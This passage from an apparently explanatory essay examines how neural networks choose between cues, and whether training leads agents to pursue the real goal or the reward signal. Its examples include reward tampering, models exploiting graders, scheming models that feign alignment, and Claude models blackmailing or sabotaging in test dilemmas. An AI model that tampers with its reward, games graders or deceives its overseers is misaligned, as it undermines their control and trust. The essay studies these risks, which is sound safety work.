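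Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment that resembles the reward problem, in which a network studies a chess book with a red arrow marking the best move in every position. Once the network can get every answer right by finding the arrow, nothing in training teaches it chess. In their view, the problem is that it fails to learn chess, not that it learns about the arrow. In the example of the box and the camera, learning both cues might not be enough, because the agent could still predict a mixture of the two numbers.

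*Representation biases* (2025) reports that teaching a network the harder cue first narrows the gap between how strongly the network represents the two cues but doesn't close it. The order of learning therefore explains only part of the gap.

### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which cue a network will use from the amount of training data. They treat the network as if it were looking for the shortest two-part code for the training labels, which adds up the same two costs as Shaw and colleagues' training objective:

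L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits per label needed for corrections. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits plus 0.6 bits per label, and a shape rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.4 bits per label. The colour rule gives the shorter total below 4,500 examples and the shape rule gives the shorter total above that.

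To test this, they used images of handwritten digits that networks had to classify as small or large. They added a colour cue, which was easy to learn but unreliable, and a watermark, which was highly predictive but required the network to memorise a set of patterns. As the theory predicts, networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape as training data increased. In a separate test, networks shifted from shape to watermarks, so more data could also lead them away from the cue the designers wanted. Having more watermark patterns to memorise delayed this shift.

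The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. But the networks changed cues gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues attribute this mismatch to their assumption that each rule uses only one kind of cue.

Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only one cue was informative, then adding up how much worse the networks' early predictions were than those of the fully trained network. On this measure, a rule is simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples. Amplifying a cue could lower the measure without changing the length of any program, so the close match doesn't show that networks favour short programs. The method is still useful because it predicts the outcome of a competition between cues from measurements of each cue alone.

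If two cues always agree, the rules based on them have the same D(p), so the rule with the lower L(p) is preferred however large N is. Occasional camera errors would change this because they raise D(p) for the world-state hypothesis. As under the volume view, with enough data this can outweigh any advantage that hypothesis has in simplicity.

Whether a real network would switch also depends on how long it trains, which the compression theory leaves out. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and simpler feed-forward networks on parity cues, with longer parities as the less available ones. With two cues and at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better cue. But with 8,000 examples and five short cues that were each right 60% of the time, both kinds often failed to learn a perfect cue of ten bits or more. With an unlimited supply of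 new examples, the feed-forward networks improved, but the transformers often did worse.

Paren's tests with a single cue suggest why. A transformer trained for 10,000 steps on an 18-bit parity task reached 75.7% accuracy on new examples when it had 8,000 training examples, but 50.1% when it had 80,000. Its accuracy was just as low on the 80,000 training examples, so it hadn't learned those either. With 100,000 steps, it learned the task perfectly from 80,000 examples. More data can make a complex rule the better choice, but the network also needs enough training steps to learn it.

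There is less evidence of this kind from language models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a model can often predict text in several ways, such as from a memorised phrase, a grammatical template or the topic. Its method uses a small model to find examples that are easy to predict early in training, then trains the main model more often on the difficult ones. This reduced the main model's loss on new text. The result fits the idea that easy cues keep a model from learning harder ones, but it doesn't show which cue the model would follow if they disagreed. The BERT tests described earlier did use examples where such cues disagreed, and copies with almost the same ordinary accuracy gave very different answers.

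### From classifiers to reward

Similar failures occur in reinforcement learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin's position during training was closely correlated with the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end rather than to the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that looks right in training but is wrong elsewhere. The paper treats reward tampering as a possible case of it.

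In another example, Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agents usually went to the gem, which suggested that they had learned to look for the colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) followed this up in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most again chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem.

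The likely reason is that an agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so it can learn to find the yellow line through either channel. When 100 agents that differed only in their random seed had to choose between a red line and a green line on a black background, they split roughly evenly. An agent's preference between the two explained about 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line.

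"Go where the red channel is bright" and "go where the green channel is bright" have programs of about the same length, so we can't predict from program length which one an agent will learn. These agents also followed a rule that doesn't correspond neatly to either "colour" or "shape". Similarly, an agent trained with the box and the camera might rely on a feature other than the two numbers its designers had in mind.

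These agents learned where to go, which isn't the same as learning what their reward depends on. Both cues were also visible properties of objects in the maze. A reward signal may not be visible, because many training methods use the reward to adjust the weights without showing it to the network. If the agent can see the box but not the camera's reading, the world-state hypothesis is based on a cue in the agent's input, while the signal hypothesis requires the agent to infer that a camera exists, so the cue experiments favour the world-state hypothesis. If the agent sees through the same camera that reads the box, the number in the picture is probably the most available cue, which favours the signal hypothesis.

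A reinforcement learner also affects its own training data. It might discover what happens when it holds up the paper, or it might settle into a routine that never separates the hypotheses. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent can keep a wrong goal when situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare in training. As a remedy, the paper studies training the agent to minimise its worst-case regret, which gives more weight to situations where the agent falls far short of the best possible reward. An idealised version of this method is guaranteed to prevent the problem, but current versions only reduce it.

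That guarantee assumes that the training reward measures the right goal. If regret is calculated from the camera's reading, an agent that doesn't use the paper scores far below the best possible. The method would emphasise those situations and push the agent towards the signal hypothesis.

The type of loss may also matter. Pezeshki and colleagues analyse only cross-entropy, but agents that predict a numerical reward often use squared error. With squared error, a network can still stop learning about a second cue once the first predicts every reward, as in the two-weight model in the previous section. Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on confident outputs might not help in that case.

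### An experiment to separate the views

None of these studies varied program length, computation and availability separately for a cue about the world and a cue about a reward signal. A direct test could train networks to predict reward from inputs containing both cues, coded so that the network has to decode each number before using it. The two numbers would agree throughout training. The researchers would then change how one cue is coded and leave the other alone. The views predict different effects on how much the network relies on the changed cue:

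| Change to one cue | Short programs | Small computations | Parameter volume | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding needs a longer table of arbitrary codes | Less reliance | Less reliance | Less reliance | Less, if learning is slower |
| Decoding repeats one short rule more times | Almost no change | Less reliance | Less reliance | Less, if learning is slower |
| The cue has lower contrast | No change | No change | Less reliance | Less reliance |
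| The network learns to decode the cue first | No change | No change | No change | More reliance |

The code table lengthens the program and enlarges the circuit together, so it can't distinguish a preference for short programs from a preference for small circuits. Repeating a rule can, because it adds computation while barely changing the program's length. These predictions apply to ordinary networks without loops. The researchers could also test smoothness by varying how often the decoded number changes when a single input changes.

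After training, the researchers would freeze the weights and set the two numbers independently. They could then estimate how strongly each number affects the predicted reward, which would also reveal networks that had learned a mixture. They should repeat each condition with the codings swapped, so that the signal has the coding first used for the world-state cue. If the network's reliance doesn't follow the coding, something else about the two cues must matter.

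The experiment would need many random seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found behaviours that appeared in only one of 512 agents, and 50 runs would miss an outcome that rare about 90% of the time.

The researchers could repeat the experiment with reinforcement learners to connect the results to agents. In one version, the signal would appear in the agent's input. In another, it would affect only the reward, and the agent would have to infer from other observations that a camera was producing the signal. Some agents could also cover the camera with the paper, while others would see only ordinary days until the researchers froze their weights. Comparing these agents would show how much of the preference comes from the network's bias and how much from the data the agent collects.

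## How pretraining changes what counts as simple

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights. Developers now usually build agents by pretraining a language model to predict a huge amount of text and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or with reinforcement learning. Before such an agent receives its first reward, its weights already hold a great deal of information about people, computers and tests. A reward hypothesis that takes hundreds of bits to describe from scratch might take only a few to describe given those weights.

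### Simplicity from an information vantage point

Conditional complexity, written K(x | q), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when the program can read some background information q. It can be far smaller than K(x), and it can't exceed K(x) by more than a small constant, because the program can ignore q. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*. A computer with no background information needs the whole text, one with decompression software needs only a compressed file, and one with an internet connection needs only a short download command. A person who has memorised the play needs only its title.

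They propose that a learner should favour whatever has a short description given everything it already has, q, which they call its information vantage point. For a fine-tuned model, q can include the pretraining data or the resulting weights. The choice of universal computer then matters much less, because a learner with an interpreter for another language in q only has to point to that interpreter. But what counts as simple now depends on q, so it can differ between two networks pretrained on different text, and the engineers who choose the text decide what will be simple for each.

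More background information doesn't always make a description shorter. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to one particular book would be about as long as the book itself, unless that book had a special place in the library, such as an altar. Neural networks have a milder form of this problem. The more internal features a network has, the more bits it takes to specify one, unless some features stand out.

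### What the regret bound guarantees

Let M^q be Solomonoff's ideal predictor with access to q. The probability it gives a sequence x is the chance that a program made of random bits, and able to read q, produces output that begins with x. Let μ_p be any rival predictor, with code p. The log loss L of a predictor is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the bits that actually occurred. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, up to a constant that depends only on the universal computer,

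L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x)

The left side is the ideal predictor's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the rival. The right side is the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data, which is how many fewer bits a learner that already has q needs to describe x if it also has p. This equals log₂[M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)], where M^(p,q) is the ideal predictor with access to both p and q.

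A rival can beat the ideal predictor only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. A program containing next year's sports results would win easily, but nobody can write that program yet. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information, even using random bits.

Sterkenburg gives a simpler bound that holds for any weighted mixture of predictors. If a rival has initial weight w in the mixture, the mixture's regret against that rival never exceeds −log₂ w. For a weight of one in a million, the regret is therefore at most about 20 bits, however long the data. The bound from Ebtekar and colleagues can be much tighter. For example, a randomised rival's code might be infinitely long because it contains infinitely many random bits, but the mutual information stays small if those bits are unrelated to the data.

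The learner's prediction the first time it sees the paper in front of the camera depends on how much weight q leads it to give each reward hypothesis. This bound doesn't determine that prediction, and neither does Bushnaq's bound in the section on parameter volume.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems "roughly approximate" this ideal. It includes the random-weight experiments described earlier, proofs that transformers with chain of thought can run any program, and arguments that language models learn from examples in a prompt much as Bayes' rule prescribes. They leave open what the bias in parameter volume implies for the optimisers developers use, and whether those optimisers minimise the norm in Jacot's theorem.

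Their ideal also assumes unlimited time, so anything a short program could derive from q counts as accessible, however long the derivation takes. They remark that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer. But fine-tuning lasts for a limited number of steps, so in practice a feature the network already computes is much easier to use than one it would still have to derive from what it has learned. Conditional complexity doesn't reflect this difference.

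### Two hypotheses the network can already represent

Developers can build a coding agent by rewarding a pretrained language model for writing code. The world-state hypothesis is that reward depends on whether the code does what the user wanted, while the signal hypothesis is that it depends on whether the code satisfies the automated grader. Pretraining text contains many explanations of what people want from software, and it also covers test suites, exam marking and ways of cheating at both. The model may therefore represent both what the user wants and what the grader checks before it receives any reward. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on OpenAI's o3, described at the start, show that a model can also act on what it has learned about a grader.

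In the earlier comparison of speed priors, the program written from scratch was 300 bits long for the world-state hypothesis and 320 for the signal hypothesis. If a pretrained network has a million features, including one for each hypothesis, picking out either feature takes log₂(1,000,000) bits, or about 20. Stating that reward follows the chosen feature adds the same few bits to both hypotheses, so the original gap almost disappears.

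Salience can then determine which feature takes fewer bits to specify. Suppose a thousand of the features are salient. A sensible code would use one bit to say whether a feature is salient, then 10 bits to pick one inside that group or 20 to pick one outside it. If the grader feature is salient and the user feature is not, the grader feature takes 11 bits and the user feature takes 21.

| What the pretrained network represents | World-state hypothesis | Signal hypothesis | Result |
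|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 bits | 320 bits | World-state favoured by about a million to one |
| Both, equally prominent | 20 bits | 20 bits | Even |
| Both, with the grader more prominent | 21 bits | 11 bits | Signal favoured by about a thousand to one |
| Only what the user wants, but three features combine to give the grader's score | 20 bits | 60 bits | World-state favoured by about a trillion to one |

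These figures are invented, and no network stores its features in such a code. But they illustrate how little the length of each hypothesis's description from scratch may matter once a network can represent both hypotheses. Salience has the same role here as availability had in the cue experiments, except that pretraining determines it.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning uses features that already exist. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons before fine-tuning. The models included some with hidden triggers and some that misbehaved across many subjects. In one case study, they conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. In another, they find that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear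 to hide it instead of removing it. An agent that has settled on one reward hypothesis may therefore still have the feature it would need for the other.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a result researchers call emergent misalignment. It is a useful test of what fine-tuning favours, because a model that is harmful in general and a model that is harmful only when it writes code would fit the training data equally well.

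Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this choice in 2025 and 2026, mainly with models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and similar datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models harmful in general. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes to its answers on other subjects. So the network can represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

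The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, reaching a lower loss for a given norm of the change in weights. It was also more stable, because random disturbances to the fine-tuned weights raised its loss less. Further training without the penalty moved the narrow solution towards the general one. The direction in the network's activations that corresponds to general misalignment also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made it important.

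Several views of simplicity can explain this. Varma and colleagues' account of grokking also relies on efficiency, and a solution that tolerates disturbance occupies a larger volume of parameter space. The narrow solution might also need a longer program, since it has to specify when to misbehave. The influence on pretraining text depends most clearly on the vantage point.

Removing a behaviour can also have broad effects. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues report in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that training a model to stop refusing requests in one domain, such as cybersecurity, can make it misaligned elsewhere.

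But the "general" solution may not be very general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict how misalignment spreads by examining the model before fine-tuning. They recorded its activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model score its answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. Answers to prompts further from the training data tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 for the models without this fine-tuning.

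That relationship is strong, but partly because of the method. Averaging scores over groups of up to 20 similar prompts removed much of the noise, and the reported correlation comes from the layer where it was highest. The automated scores also correlated only moderately with human scores (0.6). For three of the four datasets, prompts that left more freedom in how to answer also tended to lie closer to the training data. That freedom could therefore explain part of the pattern in those three, but it doesn't explain the pattern for insecure code.

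The format of the data also had a large effect. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets end up with very similar directions for misalignment, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Li, Dai and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

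Superficial features of the data can also affect these results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once. The main reason was a difference in response length. When the researchers equalized the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### When training on good behaviour stays narrow

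Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that fine-tuning does not always prefer general solutions. If it did, a few examples of good behaviour would be enough to make a model good everywhere.

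In *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model had behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

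In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million words and word fragments of this data achieved what had taken 85 million with the earlier dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which developers had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. The explanations seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants it to behave, the rate of bad choices rose to 19%.

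Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because most of the earlier safety training consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. They suggest that in situations safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on its "pretraining prior", which includes many stories about dangerous AI. As they expected, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training the underlying model on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour even when the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In one experiment, training on a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

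### Why the findings differ

The two lines of research use "general" in different ways. Soligo and colleagues call a solution general if it spreads from medical advice to other questions in a conversation, while Lindsey and Kutasov are concerned with whether training carries over to very different contexts. A feature could easily spread across subjects in conversation but have little effect when the model is running software. The distance measurements by Li, Dai and colleagues fit this explanation.

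They don't fit the advice data as well, since those conversations look very different from the tests yet worked better than data that looked similar. But text that looks different to a person may still be close in the network's activations. For example, a conversation about whether to break a rule for a good cause might lie close to a scenario in which the model could break one. Nobody has measured how close the advice data is to the tests in this sense.

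The two cases also differ in how much training has to change the model. An aligned model would almost never give bad medical advice, so fine-tuning on such advice must alter it substantially. The well-behaved responses in the dilemmas came from Claude itself, which already behaved well most of the time. As a rough illustration, an outcome the model gives a probability of 78% carries −log₂(0.78), or about 0.36 bits of information, while one it gives a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits. A well-behaved response therefore provides little information about which of the model's features to strengthen. Adding reasons to the response provides more, and also rules out narrow rules such as "don't blackmail anyone in this kind of story".

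Poor generalisation isn't inevitable either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. Their best methods also worked in long test conversations and on a benchmark the agents had not used.

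The clearest evidence that a model's starting point affects what it learns from fine-tuning comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026). Between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about a "Model Spec", a developer's description of how a model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which Spec the documents had discussed. To study reward hypotheses the same way, researchers could give one model documents that emphasise what users want and another documents about how graders work, train both with identical rewards, and test them on cases where what users want differs from what graders reward.

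### What reinforcement learning adds

In ordinary fine-tuning, developers choose the responses a model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and training strengthens those that earn more reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the agent maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the agent's policy, which gives each possible response a probability, and π₀ is the policy of the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] over the responses y that the agent produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, the best possible policy is

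π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for the response. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. Two responses that earn the same reward keep the odds they had at the start.

When the agent can't tamper with the reward signal, both reward hypotheses recommend the same responses, so the penalty doesn't directly favour either. When it can, the penalty affects how often it does. Suppose tampering earns 0.5 more reward than honest work, and the starting model would tamper once in a thousand attempts. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of tampering by e^5, or about 148, and tampers about 13% of the time. With β at 0.05, it multiplies them by about 22,000 and tampers about 96% of the time. Doubling the extra reward has the same effect as halving β, so a penalty that limits tampering for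 a small gain can fail when the gain is twice as large.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes another weakness. It proves that the penalty becomes unreliable if the starting model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour. In an unprecedented situation, this predictor can't confidently rule out simple behaviours it has never seen, such as taping a piece of paper in front of a camera. The agent can therefore adopt one that gets high reward and incur only a small penalty.

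The starting model also determines which experiments the agent runs. If the agent tampers once in a million attempts and training lasts for 100,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of discovering the extra reward. If it tampers once in 10,000 attempts, it is almost certain to. Pretraining on many accounts of cheating could therefore make the signal hypothesis more likely, both by making the feature more prominent and by making the agent more likely to try something that confirms the hypothesis.

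Small updates favour features already connected to the agent's behaviour. In the two-weight model from the section on reachability, suppose pretraining has left the weight on the box's number at 0.6 and the weight on the camera's at 0. Training on ordinary days raises both equally, to 0.8 and 0.2. When somebody holds up the paper and the box displays 0.45, the agent predicts 0.56, fairly close to the world-state hypothesis's prediction. Weight decay would gradually erase the head start, as before. A penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values would preserve it. The KL penalty acts on responses instead of weights, so it preserves the head start only indirectly.

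Kutasov and colleagues found that such a head start can last. They trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then gave all four reinforcement learning to make them less harmful. Those three kept their advantage throughout. But the rewards favoured good behaviour, so they didn't conflict with what the models had learned from the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn to exploit its rewards in environments that encourage doing so.

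## Whether a prior over programs can predict a learned goal

Even if training prefers simple solutions, whether an agent adopts the simpler of two reward hypotheses depends on how many bits separate them and how strongly training responds to a difference of that size. The most detailed attempts to answer these questions concern a related worry, that training will produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some unrelated long-term goal.

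Unlike both agents in the box and camera example, a schemer wants reward only as a means to something else, though it may know exactly what its reward depends on. A reward hypothesis is a belief, and it works as a goal only in an agent that chooses actions for the reward it predicts. The arguments about schemers concern goals, but they rely on the same reasoning from simplicity.

### Hubinger's two cases

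In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would all behave perfectly in training. The first has the designers' goal written into it. The second has a pointer, an instruction to find out what the designers want and do it. The third, a schemer, has a goal of its own but acts as if it shared the designers' goal. Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough for all three to understand what the designers want, so only inductive bias can determine which one training produces.

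Hubinger makes the case twice, once assuming low path dependence and once assuming high, because researchers disagree about how that bias works. Low path dependence means that similar training runs reach the same simple solution whatever happens early on, as grokking suggests. If path dependence is high, early differences can lead similar runs to different solutions, as happened with the copies of BERT. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence.

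In the low case, Hubinger treats a model's complexity as a sum:

complexity of the model = complexity of its world model + complexity of its planning method + complexity of its goal

All three kinds of model need roughly the same world model and planning method, so any difference in their length comes from the goal. A schemer can have whatever long-term goal is simplest, such as collecting gold coins. If the designers want something more complicated, the other two kinds need longer goals or pointers, while the schemer's goal stays the same length.

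A preference for fast computations would count against the schemer, which needs computation to work out that complying with training serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that this will help much. In a translation experiment, the smallest models that fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new examples, and Hubinger infers that developers will move away from a bias towards speed. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the size of the whole network, not how much computation a particular solution uses.

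The high case follows the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, it learns rough proxies for what earns reward, such as heading for the end of the level in the coin game described earlier. Refining a proxy brings less and less benefit, so training also improves the model's understanding of the world. Eventually, the model knows more about what training rewards than its proxies capture. Training could fix this by replacing the proxies with a pointer to the designers' goal, but the pointer may need many corrections. For example, a duckling can find its mother by following the first thing it sees, but this fails if it sees a person first. Hubinger thinks it is easier for training to turn the proxies into long-term goals, since a model with such goals has a reason to do whatever training rewards for now.

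Asked whether the reward signal itself might be an easy pointer to find, Hubinger said that a model is probably unlikely to care about it, because the signal is "usually quite complex to specify in terms of the agent's environment". It could mean the output of a formula or the state of some transistors. Hubinger expects the simplest pointer to refer to something the model already represents, such as people. This counts against the signal hypothesis for an agent with little knowledge of computers, but much less so for one trained on a lot of text about graders.

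Hubinger also suggests that designers could change the bits in the computer while keeping their instructions the same, which would show whether the model's goal concerns the bits. But in the box and camera example, those bits deliver the reward. The designers would need another channel to penalise the wrong answer, and that channel would raise the same problem as the button for marking rewards as wrong.

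### How much a simpler goal saves

Joe Carlsmith examines these arguments in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and finds that people often leave "simplicity" vague. Hubinger measures it by the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm, but that length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to measure it by the number of weights the network uses for that algorithm. Some people call a hypothesis simple because it has a high prior probability. In that sense, "simple hypotheses are more likely" is true by definition, so it predicts nothing.

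Carlsmith considers two reasons why training might favour a simpler goal. A simpler goal might increase reward by leaving more weights free for other work, or training might favour simplicity regardless of its effect on reward. Carlsmith finds the first reason more convincing and estimates how many weights a simpler goal could save. If a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million weights on average, or a millionth of the network.

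Even that figure is too high, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. If every candidate already contains the concept, only the number of bits needed to point to it matters, which is the conditional complexity described earlier. Carlsmith supposes that the network has 2^50 concepts. An efficient code can point to an average one with no more than 50 bits, so at one weight per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 weights out of a trillion.

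The extra reasoning may matter more than the gain in simplicity. If a network can do 10,000 steps in sequence and a schemer spends ten of them deciding to play along, that decision takes up 0.1% of the steps. This share is a thousand times larger than the millionth of the weights in the more generous estimate. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the loss of speed outweighs the gain in simplicity, but adds that training may not optimise hard enough to respond to either.

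These estimates assume that a simpler goal helps only by freeing resources. If training instead behaves like a draw from a prior in which each extra bit halves a goal's weight, the same savings look very different:

| Saving | Share of a trillion weights, at one weight per bit | Odds under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | One part in 50 billion | About a million to one |
| 50 bits | One part in 20 billion | About a quadrillion to one |
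| 1 million bits | One part in a million | 2^1,000,000 to one |

If one goal takes 50 fewer bits to specify than another, the saving is a negligible share of the network, but it multiplies the goal's prior odds by 2^50. Much of the disagreement about simplicity arguments is over whether the share or the odds better describes training. Gradient descent closely matched Bayesian sampling on handwritten digits, which gives some support to using odds. But the two methods disagreed about individual photographs, and nobody has shown that training responds to a 20-bit difference between two goals.

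Using odds also leads to a strange prediction. Carlsmith points out that if training selects very strongly for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should have the simplest long-term goal available, even one unrelated to its training. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest, an agent that had spent its whole training collecting gold coins would have that goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. The same reasoning would count against both reward hypotheses as goals, because a goal unrelated to the box or the camera might be simpler than either.

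### The dispute over counting

A related argument counts goals instead of measuring their length. Only a few goals would make a model value good behaviour for its own sake, but almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to behave well. If training were equally likely to produce any model that earns high reward, it would nearly always produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because training may favour one kind of model over another, just as someone who likes Mexican food best may well choose it even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

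Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. In this version, many goals would make a model a schemer and nobody knows which goals training favours, so scheming deserves substantial probability until somebody gives a reason to dismiss it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that similar reasoning would show that networks can't generalise. Their example is an experiment in which a network learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the training problems. Almost all of these functions get most new problems wrong, yet the trained network could solve new ones.

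Belrose and Pope fault the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If every side length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If every volume is equally likely, only one in eight does. A count of goals likewise depends on how one lists them. Belrose and Pope reject the hazy argument for the same reason, and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

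Hubinger replied that their parody counts functions, whereas the argument should count programs or weight settings, which changes the result for addition. Suppose a program has 20,000 bits of storage, a general rule for addition takes 500 bits, and a table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,200. The rule leaves 19,500 bits that can take any value. The table leaves only 5,800, which must also cover what the program does on other problems. Random bits therefore produce the rule about 2^13,700 times as often as the table, so an argument that counts programs predicts that networks will generalise.

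This also answers another of Belrose and Pope's parodies, which argues that an overfitting network is simple because it can output a constant on every new problem. Although the constant is simple, the network must also store a table of the training answers, which adds to its complexity.

In the discussion below the essay, Steven Byrnes describes counting and simplicity as two ways of stating the same fact. A specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that says "helpfulness", and it allows many possible goals because whatever random bits fill the blank become the goal. This argument assumes that the network has a blank to fill and that training leaves its contents to chance.

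Belrose and Pope are right that we can't conclude anything from the number of goals without specifying how likely training is to produce each one. Hubinger's correction supplies a rule for weighting programs, but the conclusion then depends on that rule, and counting the goals adds nothing. The correction also relies on the unproven claim that training produces each goal about as often as random bits would. Belrose doubts this, and wrote in an online comment that it would be a shock if networks' bias towards simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Musat has since proved such a connection for the smallest weights in looped networks, but not for the weights that training finds.

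Networks' ability to generalise doesn't show that they learn the intended goal, because a bias that rules out tables of memorised answers can still leave several general rules possible, including both reward hypotheses.

Carlsmith adds that Belrose and Pope address only arguments that ignore the route training takes. Hubinger's high path-dependence argument considers that route, but Carlsmith sees other problems with it. Gradient descent makes small changes, but removing the time limit from a goal may bring no benefit until the change is complete. Training has already pushed the model's goals towards what it rewards, so a small correction may be easier than turning them into a schemer's. And Hubinger's argument doesn't explain why training would produce a schemer instead of a model that simply wants reward.

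### Whether the network has a goal to predict

Belrose and Pope also question whether a network is a planner with a separate slot for its goal. They think goals are a way of describing patterns in behaviour, and that networks learn many habits that depend on the situation. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where most small black dots are flies, natural selection can't favour a frog that aims at flies over one that aims at black dots. Fodor considered this a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope answer that the frog has no precise inner goal, and that evolution only had to make it behave well in the situations it was likely to meet.

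An agent that has only seen ordinary days is in much the same position as the frog. There may be no fact about whether it "really" aims at the box or the camera, but there is still a fact about what it will do when somebody hands it a sheet of paper, and the designers need to know that. Describing goals as behaviour replaces the question about the agent's goal with one about its behaviour outside training, which is just as hard to answer.

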